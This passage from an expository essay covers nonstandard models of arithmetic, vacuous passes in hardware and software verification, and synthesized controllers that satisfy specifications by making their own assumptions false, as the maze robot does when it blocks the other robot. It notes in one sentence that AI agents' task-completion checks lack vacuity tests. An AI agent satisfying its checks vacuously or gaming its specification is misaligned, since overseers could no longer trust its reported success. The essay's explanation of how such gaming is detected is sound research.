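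The robot's steps are an intermediate case, because they are physical events that the owner can time with a clock. Picollo and Waxman mention an argument by Hartry Field that, given certain assumptions about cosmology, arithmetic gets a definite meaning from its links to physical vocabulary. His argument might settle what the owner means by "step", but it would not change what follows from the robot's axioms, and a program that searches for proofs can use only those axioms.

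Bays also objects that the sceptic relies on the notion in dispute. First-order formulas can have any finite length but not an infinite one, so someone who understands what a first-order theory is already understands "finite". Button and Smith (2012), in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, say the sceptic can answer this objection by borrowing model theory from the opponent and asking how, on the opponent's own view, words refer to one model rather than another. They consider this position stable, but think the sceptic is then asking the general question of how people refer to abstract objects.

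Putnam's own solution is to deny that a language in full use still needs an interpretation. On his view, people understand a language by learning how to verify its sentences, and a model in which "cat" refers to dogs is unintended simply because nobody intends the word that way. He accepts that the answers to some questions of set theory may therefore depend on human decisions.

### Whether two people mean the same numbers

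Charles Parsons asks how two people, Kurt and Michael, could find out that their numbers have the same structure. Each has his own words for "number", "zero" and "successor", and each accepts the axioms, including induction for predicates that use the other's words. Dedekind's pairing then works within their shared language. In second-order logic, one can prove that if Kurt's numbers and Michael's numbers both satisfy the axioms, there is an isomorphism between them. The proof doesn't mention models or truth, so it doesn't require choosing between the full reading and Henkin's. Philosophers call this result internal categoricity.

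In a 2018 book, Button and Walsh explore a consequence they call intolerance. For each sentence of arithmetic, second-order logic proves that either the sentence holds in every structure that satisfies the axioms, or its negation does. They suggest that this makes it hard to maintain that arithmetic is indeterminate.

But Kurt and Michael may agree and both be wrong. Internal categoricity is provable, so it also holds on Henkin's reading, where both men's numbers may include nonstandard ones. If both accept the axiom "second-order PA proves a contradiction", they can prove both that their numbers match and that the contradiction-searching robot will press the button. Button and Walsh acknowledge in their earlier article that internal categoricity cannot refute the sceptic and shows at most that different people are engaged in the same practice.

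Picollo and Waxman add that intolerance covers sentences only one at a time. To claim that every sentence of arithmetic has a definite truth value, a defender would have to infer "each of these statements is true" from "each of them is provable". Löb's theorem blocks that inference within second-order PA, just as it prevents an agent from trusting a successor that uses the same theory.

Parsons distrusted second-order logic and wanted a first-order version of the result. Maddy and Väänänen show that induction over the joint vocabulary is not enough in a language with only zero and successor. Suppose Kurt's numbers are the ordinary ones, Michael's include nonstandard ones but make the same sentences true, and nothing links the two systems. Every instance of induction then holds, but the systems are not isomorphic. An isomorphism becomes provable if a further copy of PA covers both systems,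 because its numbers can encode lists of pairs. However, Kurt then has to reason from outside his own arithmetic.

The everyday concept of number may also be less definite than philosophers assume. Maddy and Väänänen cite experiments in which Josephine Relaford-Doyle and Rafael Núñez showed students a visual argument that the first n odd numbers add up to n². These students all understood the claim and expected it to hold for the next few numbers, but nearly 40% of those without mathematical training, and 10% of those with it, thought a large counterexample could plausibly exist.

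### Tennenbaum's theorem

Tennenbaum's theorem, from 1959, suggests a way to exclude nonstandard models without mentioning sets. According to the theorem, no countable nonstandard model of PA has computable addition or multiplication. Addition is computable if the model's elements can be labelled with the ordinary natural numbers so that a program can always find the label of a sum from the labels of the two elements. The proof for addition uses programs that halt after a nonstandard number of steps.

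1. Let c be a nonstandard number. By PA, the model contains a number a that records, in its prime factors, which programs halt with output 0 within c steps. For each ordinary n, the nth prime divides a exactly when program n does so in the model.
2. Let S be the set of ordinary numbers n for which this happens. S contains every program that really halts with output 0 and no program that really halts with output 1.
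3. No program can decide which numbers are in such a set. If one could, another program could look up its own number, then output 1 if it is in S and 0 if it is not. Either result contradicts step 2.
4. Computable addition would make it possible to decide S. To test n, let p be the nth prime, and search for an element y and a remainder r less than p such that p copies of y plus r equal a. PA guarantees that they exist, so the search ends, and n is in S exactly when r is 0.

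*An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (Hermes and Kirst, 2023) has since given a proof of the theorem that a computer can check.

People can add, and that ability seems to be part of what they mean by "plus". If so, addition in the intended model is computable, and by Tennenbaum's theorem that model is the standard one. In *Computational Structuralism*, Halbach and Leon Horsten therefore identify the intended models with systems of notation that satisfy the axioms and have computable operations. In *Vom Zählen zu den Zahlen*, Horsten still holds that people single out the numbers by what they assert about them together with what they can compute.

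Button and Smith accept that the argument is sound but argue that it could not convince a sceptic. A function is computable if a program always returns its value after finitely many steps, and the sceptic doubts that people have a definite notion of "finitely many". Button and Smith compare the argument with a much simpler and plainly circular one, that people can count backwards from any number to zero, so every number has finitely many predecessors and the intended model is standard. Halbach and Horsten respond that they mean a practical ability to manipulate signs. But in practice people can add only fairly small numbers, and what they could do "in principle" again means what they could do in any finite number of steps.

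Because of this circularity, writing the condition into a specification also fails. PA already proves that some program computes addition, so this is true in nonstandard models too, where the program takes a nonstandard number of steps to add nonstandard numbers. An axiom stating that addition is computable would therefore exclude none of these models.

The theorem also depends on which operations are taken as basic. *How to escape Tennenbaum's theorem* (2022) constructs a computable nonstandard model of a theory that is PA in a different vocabulary, with the terms of each theory definable in the other. Defenders of the proposal must therefore explain why addition in particular has to be computable, though they can reply that addition is what people learn. *A theory satisfying a strong version of Tennenbaum's theorem* (Lutz and Walsh, 2023) constructs a theory none of whose equivalents has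 a computable model, so changing its vocabulary cannot produce one. PA does not have this property.

### Claims with a stated bound

The dispute does not affect claims with a stated finite bound. Every model of PA begins with a copy of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and PA proves that the only numbers below 100 are 0 to 99. Whether a given program halts within 100 steps depends only on a finite calculation whose result PA can prove, so the answer is the same in every model. Button and Smith also note that people who accept PA cannot disagree about any arithmetical sentence without quantifiers, whichever model they have in mind.

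The bound must be a particular ordinary number, because "within k steps, for some k" only means "eventually", and in a nonstandard model k may be nonstandard. Checking a proof is a bounded task, so a given list of lines is a valid proof in PA + H either in every model or in none. A valid proof may still end in the false statement that the contradiction-searching robot halts.

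## Vacuous passes in verification and how they are detected

Engineers who verify a particular design don't need axioms to single out the intended structure, because the design is that structure. They write a formula and a program checks whether the design satisfies it, but the design may satisfy it vacuously.

The standard automatic method is model checking. The engineer describes the design as a finite set of states, with rules for which state can follow which, and writes the requirement in temporal logic. A model checker then examines every state the design can reach. If some run violates the formula, the checker prints that run as a counterexample; otherwise, it reports a pass. As Purandare and Somenzi note in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, this saves the user from inventing test cases, but the check is only as thorough as the formulas. A pass comes with no run to inspect, so the engineer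 sees the same result whether the design answered every request or never received one.

### Replacing a part and checking again

Take the requirement that every request eventually gets an acknowledgement, G(request → F ack), and three small designs.

- The **silent** design has a single state, "idle", which repeats forever. No request ever occurs.
- The **working** design can stay in "idle" for any number of steps, or forever. If it leaves, it goes through "request", "processing" and "acknowledge", one step each, and returns to "idle".
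- The **blinking** design sends an acknowledgement at every second step and ignores its inputs. Requests can arrive at any time.

All three satisfy the formula. To check whether the acknowledgement part affected the result, the engineer replaces F ack with "false" and runs the checker again. The new formula, G(request → false), is true only if no request ever occurs. It passes on the silent design, so the original formula would have passed there with any formula in place of F ack. It fails on the working design, and the checker prints a run that starts "idle, request".

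The request part needs the opposite replacement, "true", which gives G(true → F ack), or simply GF ack. This formula requires acknowledgements to keep coming whether or not there are requests. The blinking design satisfies it too, so its acknowledgements don't depend on requests. The working design fails it because it can stay idle forever. Ball and Kupferman gave both new formulas as stronger versions of the original, and a tool can generate them automatically.

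When a replacement makes the formula fail, the counterexample is called an interesting witness. It shows the design meeting the original requirement non-vacuously. The run that starts "idle, request" violates the new formula, but the original formula holds on every run of the design, so an acknowledgement must follow the request. An engineer can read the run to check whether the acknowledgement came for the right reason.

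As in the robot's office, a vacuous pass doesn't show why there are no requests. The engineer may have forgotten to connect an input.

### Why one replacement can be enough

The general definition comes from Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa. In Purandare and Somenzi's wording, a formula passes vacuously if it passes and some part of it can be changed arbitrarily without affecting the outcome. There are infinitely many possible changes, but if the part occurs only once, testing one replacement is enough.

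This is because of polarity. A part of a formula is positive if it is under an even number of negations and negative if it is under an odd number. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so A is under one more negation than B. Making a positive part true at fewer steps can only make the whole formula harder to satisfy, so the hardest replacement is "false". If the formula passes with "false" in that place, it passes with anything there. For a negative part, the hardest replacement is "true". In G(request → F ack), the acknowledgement is positive and the request is negative, so the two tests used different replacements.

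Purandare and Somenzi replace only the smallest parts of a formula, the individual signals. Replacing a larger part with the value that makes the formula hardest to satisfy is at least as strict a test as doing the same to one signal inside it. So if every replacement of a single signal fails, every larger replacement will fail too.

A formula with 20 signals still needs up to 20 extra checks. If a checker runs them separately, the number of parts it evaluates grows with the square of the formula's length. Purandare and Somenzi's algorithm evaluates the original formula and its variants together, working up from the smallest parts, most of which the variants have in common. The set of states that satisfies a variant is also a bound on the set that satisfies the original, and the algorithm uses this bound to shorten the calculation. The worst case is still quadratic, but in most of their experiments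 the full test took about as long as an ordinary check, and occasionally less.

### Parts that occur more than once

The formula G(p → X p) requires that once p is true, it stays true. p occurs twice, negatively to the left of the arrow and positively to the right. Replacing both occurrences with "false" gives G(false → X false), and replacing both with "true" gives G(true → X true). Both formulas are true of every design, so both tests pass even if p matters, as it does when p represents an alarm that must not switch itself off.

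Under the original definition, a subformula p is irrelevant if replacing it with any formula would leave the result unchanged. Roy Armoni and colleagues objected in 2003 that this makes the answer depend on details unrelated to the requirement. Gurfinkel and Chechik cite G(p → X p) as an example. If p is the design's only signal and is always on, any formula about p has the same truth value at every step, so every replacement passes and p counts as irrelevant. But if the design also has an unrelated clock that is on at every second step, replacing p with the clock gives G(clock → X clock), which fails, so p counts as relevant.

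Under Armoni and colleagues' definition, a part is irrelevant if the formula still holds when a new signal x replaces every occurrence of the part, however x changes from step to step and whether or not any formula about the design describes that pattern. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, write this as ∀x.φ[ψ ← x], where ψ is the part and φ the whole formula. In the example, x may be on at one step and off at the next, so the new formula fails and p counts as relevant with or without the clock. This definition makes it harder for a part to count as irrelevant, but the verdict is the same as before if the part occurs only once. For linear temporal logic, the test is in the same complexity class as model checking.

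Branching-time logics can also describe what could happen from a given state, as in "the robot can always still reach the door". Gurfinkel and Chechik show that Armoni and colleagues' definition is not robust for these logics, and they propose a replacement. In the worst case, their test takes exponential time for CTL, a common branching-time logic, and even longer for its extension CTL*. For formulas that only make claims about all runs, the test is no harder than model checking. *Semantic Vacuity* (2015) proposes another definition and an algorithm that was efficient on real examples.

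### How often formulas pass vacuously

Beer and colleagues, quoted by Gurfinkel and Chechik, reported in 1997 that about 20% of specifications typically pass vacuously during the first verification runs of a new hardware design. According to Beer and colleagues, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment. The report summarises one laboratory's experience with first runs, before anyone has had a chance to correct the mistakes.

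Purandare and Somenzi checked 588 formulas on 88 designs, and 470 of the formulas passed. Replacing individual signals produced 2,880 variants, of which 547 also passed. These vacuous passes affected 100 formulas, about a fifth of those that had passed, in 35 designs. Eight designs accounted for 435 of the 547 vacuous passes.

They also ran the IBM laboratory's test, which replaces only one part of each formula, on the 411 formulas it could handle. It found vacuous passes in 34 formulas from eight designs. One of their examples, a circuit that multiplies floating-point numbers in three clock cycles, shows how this narrower test misses problems. Most of the circuit's requirements have the form G(p → XXX q), which means that whenever p is true of the inputs, q is true of the output three steps later. The IBM test replaces q with "false". The new formula fails if p ever occurs, and p can occur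 in the first cycle, so the test finds nothing.

Replacing the signals one at a time revealed more. One formula required that whenever a multiplication started with two valid inputs, the output was valid too. "Valid" excluded certain very small numbers that the circuit does not handle. Of the formula's 24 variants, 20 passed. Purandare and Somenzi examined them and found that the description of the environment never set the multiplier's start input. They also found that an overflow could corrupt the highest bit of the exponent, and that the output was always valid, so the condition about the inputs was unnecessary.

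Some vacuous passes are harmless. In the dining philosophers problem, each pair of neighbours at a round table shares one chopstick, which they may not both hold at once. Each philosopher holds neither chopstick, the left one, the right one or both, and the formula lists the forbidden combinations of these four states. If the design stores each state as two bits, one for each chopstick, the test reports that a shorter formula about single bits would do. The two formulas are equivalent, so the original checks the design just as well. Purandare and Somenzi call such reports noise and consider them acceptable. They write that most of the vacuous passes they found led to better verification, but give no count.

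Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015), in *Vacuity in practice*, are less willing to accept this tradeoff, because users may wait a long time for results that don't interest them. They look only for temporal antecedent failure, which extends antecedent failure to temporal logic, where a condition may span several steps, such as a request followed by a grant. In their experience, this kind of vacuity always indicates a problem. The checker can detect and explain it using the automaton it has already built for the original formula, so the extra running time was negligible. Their experience agrees with IBM's, but both used a narrow test, and wider tests find more errors but also produce noise.

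Vacuity checks are now routine in hardware verification. *Timed vacuity* notes that most industrial model-checking tools include them, and extends the idea to time limits, so that engineers can check whether a limit such as "within five seconds" has any effect on a pass. *Bounded Loops* (2026) also calls vacuity checking standard in commercial model checkers, but notes that no equivalent exists for the tests and commands that usually decide whether an AI agent has finished its task.

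### Specifications that are vacuous in every design

Some specifications contain an idle part whatever the design. Fisman and colleagues give this example:

G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant)

At every step, "busy" is either true or false, so the two halves together mean GF grant, and the "busy" signal has no effect. Fisman and colleagues don't expect anyone to write this formula as it stands, but in a long specification the two halves may be pages apart, and it is hard to keep track of how the signals are related.

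A specification can be defined as inherently vacuous in two ways. Under the first definition, some part of the specification can be replaced with an arbitrary signal x to give an equivalent specification. Under the second, every design that satisfies the specification satisfies it vacuously, though the part that does not matter may differ from one design to another. The two definitions are equivalent. Suppose that no single part is irrelevant in every design that satisfies the specification. Then for each part there is a satisfying design in which that part matters. These designs can be combined into one large design with several starting states. The large design satisfies the specification because each of its runs belongs to one of the smaller designs, and every part matters somewhere in it. It therefore satisfies the specification without doing so vacuously, so the second definition does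 not hold either.

The argument requires designs with more than one possible run. A design with a single run can satisfy the specification "p or q" only vacuously, because q is idle if p is true at the start, and p is idle if q is true. Yet neither part is idle in general, since a design with one run that starts with only p true and another that starts with only q true needs both parts to pass.

Inherent vacuity matters most when the specification comes before the design, especially if a program will build the design from it, because there is not yet a design on which to run the ordinary vacuity test. For a system without inputs, testing for inherent vacuity is no harder than checking whether any run satisfies the formula. For a system with an environment, it is no harder than checking whether any controller can meet the specification. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1)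 Specifications*, applied such a test to published benchmarks in GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic in which engineers list what they assume about the environment and what the system must guarantee. They found that vacuous elements were common and that removing them could significantly reduce the time a program needed to build the controller.

### Cover properties

Engineers often look for a witness directly. According to Siemens, which sells chip verification software, a common source of vacuous proofs is a condition that combines a signal with its opposite. This can be hard to spot because signals pass through a lot of logic and may change names from one block of a chip to the next. The engineer's assumptions about the inputs can also rule out a condition that could otherwise be met.

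A cover property catches both mistakes. The engineer describes a situation, and the tool searches for a run in which it occurs, called a witness. For example, a cover property for "a request arrives" requires at least one run in which a request arrives, so an empty set of runs cannot satisfy it.

Kani, a model checker for Rust programs, has had a cover command since 2023. *Cover statement*, the command's design document, describes a programmer who wants to test lists of up to five numbers but tells Kani to assume that the length is less than five. Every check could pass, although no run contains a list of length five. A cover property for that length exposes the mistake, because Kani reports that nothing satisfies it.

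The command can also check whether a program can behave in a given way. Kani (2023) gives the example of cubing 16-bit numbers, where results wrap round to 0 after 65,535. Some numbers greater than 8, such as 16,386, have cubes that wrap round to 8, but no number greater than 27 has a cube that wraps round to 27.

An assertion on a line that no run reaches cannot fail, so the tool reports no failure. If a cover property is on that line, Kani reports it as unreachable, which may mean that the proof is incomplete. The programmer still has to interpret the result, because some cover properties should be impossible to satisfy. Kani's documentation includes one for five-byte text with at most one character, which nothing satisfies because a character in the encoding used takes at most four bytes.

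### A contract that nobody can fulfil

Programs that are too large or complicated for a search through all their states can still be verified by proof. The programmer attaches a contract to each function, with preconditions that must be true when the function starts and postconditions that must be true when it ends. A tool proves that if the preconditions are true, the postconditions will be too. This is an "if A then B" statement, so antecedent failure can occur here too.

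Blanchard, Correnson and colleagues (2024), in *No Smoke without Fire*, give an example for Frama-C, a verification tool for programs in C. In simplified notation, it reads:

```
requires x < 0
requires x > 0
ensures  result == 42

f(x) { return x }
```

The function returns its input, which need not be 42, yet Frama-C reports that it has proved all three goals. No number is both less than and greater than 0, so no call can meet the function's preconditions, and the contract doesn't cover calls that fail to meet them. If another function in the program called f, Frama-C would try to prove the preconditions at that call and fail. But nothing in the program calls its outermost functions, so their preconditions are not checked this way.

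The remedy is a smoke test, in which the tool inserts "assert false" into the program and tries to prove it. This should be impossible, because "false" can be proved at a point in the program only if no permitted run reaches that point. With smoke tests enabled, Frama-C inserts the statement just after the preconditions of f, proves it, and warns the user that the smoke test has failed.

Contradictions can also come from the contract of a function whose code is not available to the tool. In another of Blanchard and colleagues' examples, a program sets x to 0, calls an external function and returns x. Under its contract, the external function increases x by 1 and changes nothing in memory. Frama-C has no code to check this contract against, so it assumes the contract is true. The assumptions after the call contradict each other, so Frama-C proves that the program returns 42. A smoke test placed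 after the call reveals the problem. Frama-C does not need a test at every line, because if no run can reach the first of several consecutive statements, none can reach the rest.

Contradictory assumptions can make theorems in proof assistants such as Lean vacuous in the same way.

Certora, whose software verifies programs that run on blockchains, applies the same method to rules. A rule lists requirements, performs operations and ends with an assertion. An example in Certora's *Vacuity* requires both x > y and y > x, then asserts "false". By default, the software marks this rule as verified. Certora's *Checking Specifications* explains that, with the sanity option on, the software also adds "assert false" at the end of the rule to check whether any run reaches that point.

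Real cases are usually less obvious, and often come from several requirements that are harmless individually. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* describes a rule that deposits money, transfers it to someone, and asserts that the recipient's balance is now positive. The rule uses the same transaction details for both operations. However, the blockchain program cancels the deposit unless the caller sends money with it, and cancels the transfer if the caller sends money with that. At least one operation is therefore always cancelled. By default, Certora's software ignores any run in which this happens, so no run reaches the assertion and the rule passes whatever the program does with the money.

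Certora also has a built-in rule that tests whether each operation can finish at all. If an operation cannot, every rule that uses it is vacuous. Certora's *Built-in Rules* says the probable cause is the user's setup of the tool, especially its limit on loop iterations, and so recommends running this test at the start of a project.

For an assertion of the form "if p then q", the software's advanced mode checks whether p is always false, whether p is always true, and whether q is always true. One of Certora's examples is the assertion "if x < 5, then x ≥ 0" for a type of number that cannot be negative. Since x ≥ 0 is always true for that type, the condition x < 5 has no effect. Perhaps the programmer meant to use a type that allows negative numbers.

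### Which statements a proof used

Smoke tests need extra proofs. A tool can instead check which statements were used in the proof it already has. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) describes how this works in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

To prove a goal, Dafny has a solver search for a case in which all the assumptions are true and the goal is false. If no such case exists, the solver can list the statements it used to rule one out, called an unsatisfiable core. If the goal is not on the list, the assumptions alone lead to a contradiction, and the proof is vacuous.

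In Tomb and Joshi's example, a function's contract requires it to find a given number in a list, at a position strictly between two limits. The calling program passes it the list 42, 43 and the limits 0 and 1. No whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the function cannot meet its contract. Dafny still proves the program's assertion that the number at the position found is 45, which is not in the list. The contract looks reasonable and causes no trouble when the limits are further apart, so a reader could easily miss the mistake. With the option `--warn-contradictory-assumptions`, which Dafny's *Proof dependencies* (2023) introduced, Dafny warns that it completed the proof without using the goal.

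The list reveals other gaps. An assumption that appears in no proof is unnecessary. A program statement that appears in none is either unreachable or unconstrained, meaning that verification would still succeed however the programmer changed it. Tomb and Joshi illustrate this with a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. The contract requires a sorted list, but Dafny only has to prove that the program never reads beyond the list's ends. That is true of unsorted lists too, so the requirement is unnecessary. The statements that return the answer are unconstrained, so the program could return any number and still pass.

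Verification researchers call this coverage, by analogy with the share of a program that a set of tests executes. Before tools used unsatisfiable cores, they measured coverage by mutation, which means changing one piece of the design and verifying it again. If the working design from the start of this section spent a second step in "processing", it would still satisfy G(request → F ack), so the specification does not constrain the length of the delay. Mutation is slow because every change needs a new proof. Tomb and Joshi found that their method added modest overhead to verification on a large body of industrial Dafny code.

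### False alarms, missed contradictions and wrong specifications

A smoke test can fail when nothing is wrong, because programmers deliberately write some code that they expect never to run. Examples are a check for division by zero in a function whose contract already excludes zero, and a defence against hardware tampering. Frama-C lets programmers mark such code as intentionally unreachable, and gives no warning once it proves that the code is unreachable. Certora recommends beginning with the basic checks because the advanced mode flags some correct rules.

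A proof can be vacuous even when these checks give no warning. A smoke test reveals a contradiction only if the prover derives "false" from it, and provers regularly fail to find proofs that exist. Blanchard and colleagues therefore compare their method to testing, which can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out. Checking the unsatisfiable core can also miss a contradiction, because the solver does not always return the smallest possible core. The core may then include the goal even though the assumptions already contradict each other. Tomb and Joshi have not seen this cause trouble in practice, but they have not measured how often it happens.

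A specification can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. Suppose two requests arrive, at steps 1 and 2, and the design sends a single acknowledgement at step 3. G(request → F ack) is true of this run, since an acknowledgement follows each request. The checks also pass, because requests occur, acknowledgements stop when there are no requests, and each part of the formula matters. But if the engineer wanted one acknowledgement for each request, the formula is wrong, and replacing its parts will not reveal the error.

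Mutation testing may help. Certora's documentation recommends it for measuring coverage and warns that Certora's vacuity check is not a good measure of coverage. Suppose a design receives two requests and sends an acknowledgement for each, and the engineer removes the first acknowledgement. The formula still passes, which suggests that it does not count acknowledgements. The engineer then has to decide whether it should, since one acknowledgement might be meant to cover both requests. If the original design sends only one acknowledgement, there is no second one to remove, and mutation does not reveal that one is missing.

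## Controllers that make their own assumptions false

Vacuity checks show whether an existing design satisfies a specification only because the specification's condition never arises. In reactive synthesis, there is no design yet, and a program builds a controller to satisfy the specification. If the specification has the form "if A then B", the program may build a controller that prevents A. For example, the office robot could lock the door so that nobody can make a request.

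### Building a controller from a specification

*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) describes synthesis as an endless game. At each step, the environment chooses the inputs, such as sensor readings, and the system chooses the outputs. The system wins if the resulting sequence of inputs and outputs satisfies the specification. If the system has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does, the specification is realizable, and the synthesis program turns that strategy into a controller. Otherwise, no controller can guarantee that the specification is satisfied, and the program can return a strategy for the environment that shows why.

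First attempts at a specification are often unrealizable because they assume too little about the environment. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, give a simplified example from their work on hardware. Every request must eventually receive a grant, but the grant signal must be off in the step after any grant or cancellation. No controller can meet both requirements, because the environment can cancel at every step. The engineer could assume that nobody ever cancels, but a controller built on that assumption would ignore the cancel signal. It is enough to make the weaker assumption that after every request there is eventually a step with either a grant or no cancellation. Some specifications have no single weakest assumption that would make them realizable, so the engineer has to choose which assumption to use.

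Once the engineer adds assumptions, the specification becomes "if the environment satisfies the assumptions, the guarantees hold". The controller must satisfy this conditional in every possible environment.

### Winning by breaking the "if"

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares a controller that makes its own assumptions false to a football coach who promises to win a match if none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring one of them in the last few minutes.

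They also give an example with requests and grants, which fits the office robot. The assumptions are that the staff keep making requests forever, but never make a new one while an earlier one is waiting. If these hold, the robot must answer each request at the next step. A robot that never answers satisfies this specification. After the first request, the staff must either ask again while that request is still waiting or stop asking. Both choices break an assumption, so the robot is not required to answer.

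Many synthesis tools use a restricted kind of specification called Generalized Reactivity(1), or GR(1). Its core has the form

(GF a₁ ∧ ... ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ ∧ ... ∧ GF gₙ)

where GF p means that p is true infinitely often. The a's are assumptions about the environment and the g's are the controller's goals. Each side can also include safety requirements. Synthesis from full temporal logic can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, whereas for GR(1) the time is quadratic in the size of the game.

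GR(1) tools usually read the conditional more strictly than ordinary logic does. The controller must keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions, even if the environment is bound to break some assumption later. This rules out the silent robot, which breaks a safety guarantee at the step after the first request, before the staff have broken any assumption. But if the guarantee is only that the robot eventually answers each request, a liveness property, staying silent still satisfies the specification. As Bloem and colleagues point out, the robot has not violated that guarantee before the assumptions fail.

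### Two robots in a maze

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, found the same behaviour in the output of the synthesis tool slugs. Their example is a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls separate the upper and lower cells at both ends, so a robot can change rows only in the middle column. The controlled robot starts at the lower right and must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. The environment controls a second robot, which starts at the lower left. In each round the second robot moves first, and the controlled robot sees that move before making its own. Each can move one cell or stay put, and neither can enter an occupied cell.

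Without assumptions the task is impossible, because the second robot could sit in the middle column forever. The specification therefore assumes that the second robot visits its own two corners, the lower left and upper right, infinitely often. This requires it to keep crossing the middle column, so it always leaves the column eventually.

A sensible controller makes the first robot take turns with the second. The first robot waits until the second has gone up, moves into the lower middle cell, and waits there until the second reaches the upper right corner. Then it goes up and turns left to its goal. The return journey works the same way.

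The controller from slugs instead blocks the second robot. If the second robot goes up first, the controlled robot moves to the lower left corner and stays there forever, so the second robot can never visit that corner again. If the second robot hesitates at the start, the controlled robot moves into the middle column and stays there forever, which shuts the second robot in. In both cases the controlled robot never reaches the upper left corner. The controller still satisfies the specification, because the specification assumes that the second robot visits both of its corners infinitely often, and the controller makes that impossible. The strict reading doesn't rule this out, because standing still breaks no safety guarantee.

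### Leaving the environment a way to keep its assumptions

Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement they call non-conflictingness. Every finite play possible under the controller must have an infinite continuation, also possible under that controller, in which the environment's assumptions hold. The controller from slugs fails this requirement once it parks for good, because no later move by the second robot can make the assumptions hold. The controller that takes turns meets it. If the environment satisfies the assumptions whenever the controller makes that possible, a non-conflicting controller ensures that both the assumptions and the guarantees hold.

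This requirement concerns all of a controller's possible traces taken together. Suppose that the controlled robot stands in the lower left corner forever while the second robot stays at the upper right. The controlled robot may have parked for good, or it may be ready to leave as soon as the second robot heads back. The trace is the same in both cases. Only the controller's other possible traces show what the controlled robot would have done if the second robot had moved. An engineer therefore has to change the algorithm itself to obtain non-conflictingness. Adding another temporal formula to the guarantees can't achieve it, since a formula of linear temporal logic is evaluated on each trace separately.

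The usual GR(1) algorithm works backwards from the controller's goals. It counts a state as winning if the controller can either force progress towards a goal from there or keep the environment from fulfilling an assumption. The new algorithm adds another loop. If the controller can't force progress from a state, that state now counts as winning only if some path leads from it towards the goal, which the controller can follow if the environment cooperates.

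The method also requires that every trace that meets the guarantees meets the assumptions. When this condition fails, Majumdar and colleagues add the missing assumptions to the controller's goals. This doesn't change the meaning of the conditional, because "if A then B" is equivalent to "if A then both A and B".

The new algorithm has the same worst-case bound on the number of steps as the usual one, as long as it handles whole sets of states at once, but on a series of mazes it was about ten times slower and produced much larger controllers. In a maze with 20 rows and 20 goals for each robot, the usual algorithm took 21 seconds and produced a controller with 64 states, while the new one took 201 seconds and produced one with 5,799 states. However, the usual algorithm's controller blocked the second robot in every maze, which takes little memory. When Majumdar and colleagues let the second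 robot jump over the controlled one, which made blocking impossible, the usual algorithm's controller for the same maze grew to 3,926 states.

Non-conflictingness requires only that some continuation exist, and a real environment may not be able to follow it. Suppose the second robot has to return to the lower left to recharge before it can go on to the upper right, but the controlled robot is waiting in the lower middle cell and blocks the way back. A route that would satisfy the assumptions is still open, but the second robot can't take it because it can't recharge first.

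### Testing whether the assumptions are breakable

An engineer can check for this problem before building a controller, using a test devised by Maoz and Ringert. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) built the test into a tool for programming robots. The test drops all the controller's safety guarantees and replaces its goals with "false", which no trace satisfies. The controller can then win only by forcing the environment to break an assumption. If it can do so from some state that the environment can reach, the specification is not well-separated. The maze specification fails because the robot can still win by parking, even with an impossible goal.

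The well-separation test checks whether any controller could win by making its own assumptions false, whereas a vacuity check examines one finished design. A specification can therefore fail the test even though a good controller exists for it, as in the maze.

The test can also give false alarms, because it ignores rules that the real controller must follow. Conner and colleagues used it on a simulated delivery robot. One assumption was that the robot never carries two items at once. The test flagged this assumption because a controller could break it by picking up a second item, although the controller's own rules forbade that. Rewriting the assumption to restrict the next state instead of the current one removed the alarm in all seven versions they compared, without changing the synthesised controllers.

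Chatterjee and colleagues use a similar condition to choose assumptions. An assumption should restrict only the environment, so the environment must be able to satisfy it whatever the system does. Bloem and colleagues consider this condition rather strong. It would rule out the maze's assumption, since the second robot cannot get past a robot that does not move.

### Other ways to treat assumptions

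Bloem and colleagues compare synthesis methods by how they rank the four possible outcomes. Only the order of the numbers within each column matters.

| Assumptions | Guarantees | Standard | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | met | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| kept | not met | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| broken | met | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| broken | not met | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Standard synthesis counts the parked robot's behavior as fully correct. It also lets a controller stop working when the environment breaks an assumption on its own. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that has to work only while fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, the system may stop serving every plane. Error-resilient methods favor controllers that keep working after such a violation, but they don't require the controller to help the environment keep the assumptions. The cooperative ranking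 places the parked robot's result lowest of the four.

D'Ippolito and colleagues, whose work Bloem and colleagues review, define two standards for controllers. An assumption-preserving controller never prevents the environment from keeping its assumptions, a condition close to non-conflictingness. A best-effort controller may prevent this, but only where every controller that achieves the guarantees would have to. The parked robot meets neither standard, because it blocks others when it could have reached its goals by taking turns.

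Cooperative methods go further and treat the environment as a second process with its own specification. The simplest of them builds a controller for each process so that together they meet both specifications. But each controller may work only with the other controller it was designed alongside. Suppose one process must send a pulse infinitely often, never twice in a row, and the other must repeat each pulse one step later. If the first sends a pulse at every third step, the second can run on a fixed three-step timer without reading the first's output. The second then fails if an engineer replaces the first with a process that sends a pulse at every second step.

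Assume-guarantee synthesis, a method by Chatterjee and Henzinger, prevents this by requiring each controller to work with every partner that meets its own specification. The second process then has to listen and copy. This stricter requirement leaves some tasks without a solution. For example, if the second process may never be silent for two steps in a row, it can succeed with a partner that sends a pulse at every second step, but not with a slower one that also meets its specification. Assume-guarantee synthesis therefore finds no solution, even though the two processes could still cooperate.

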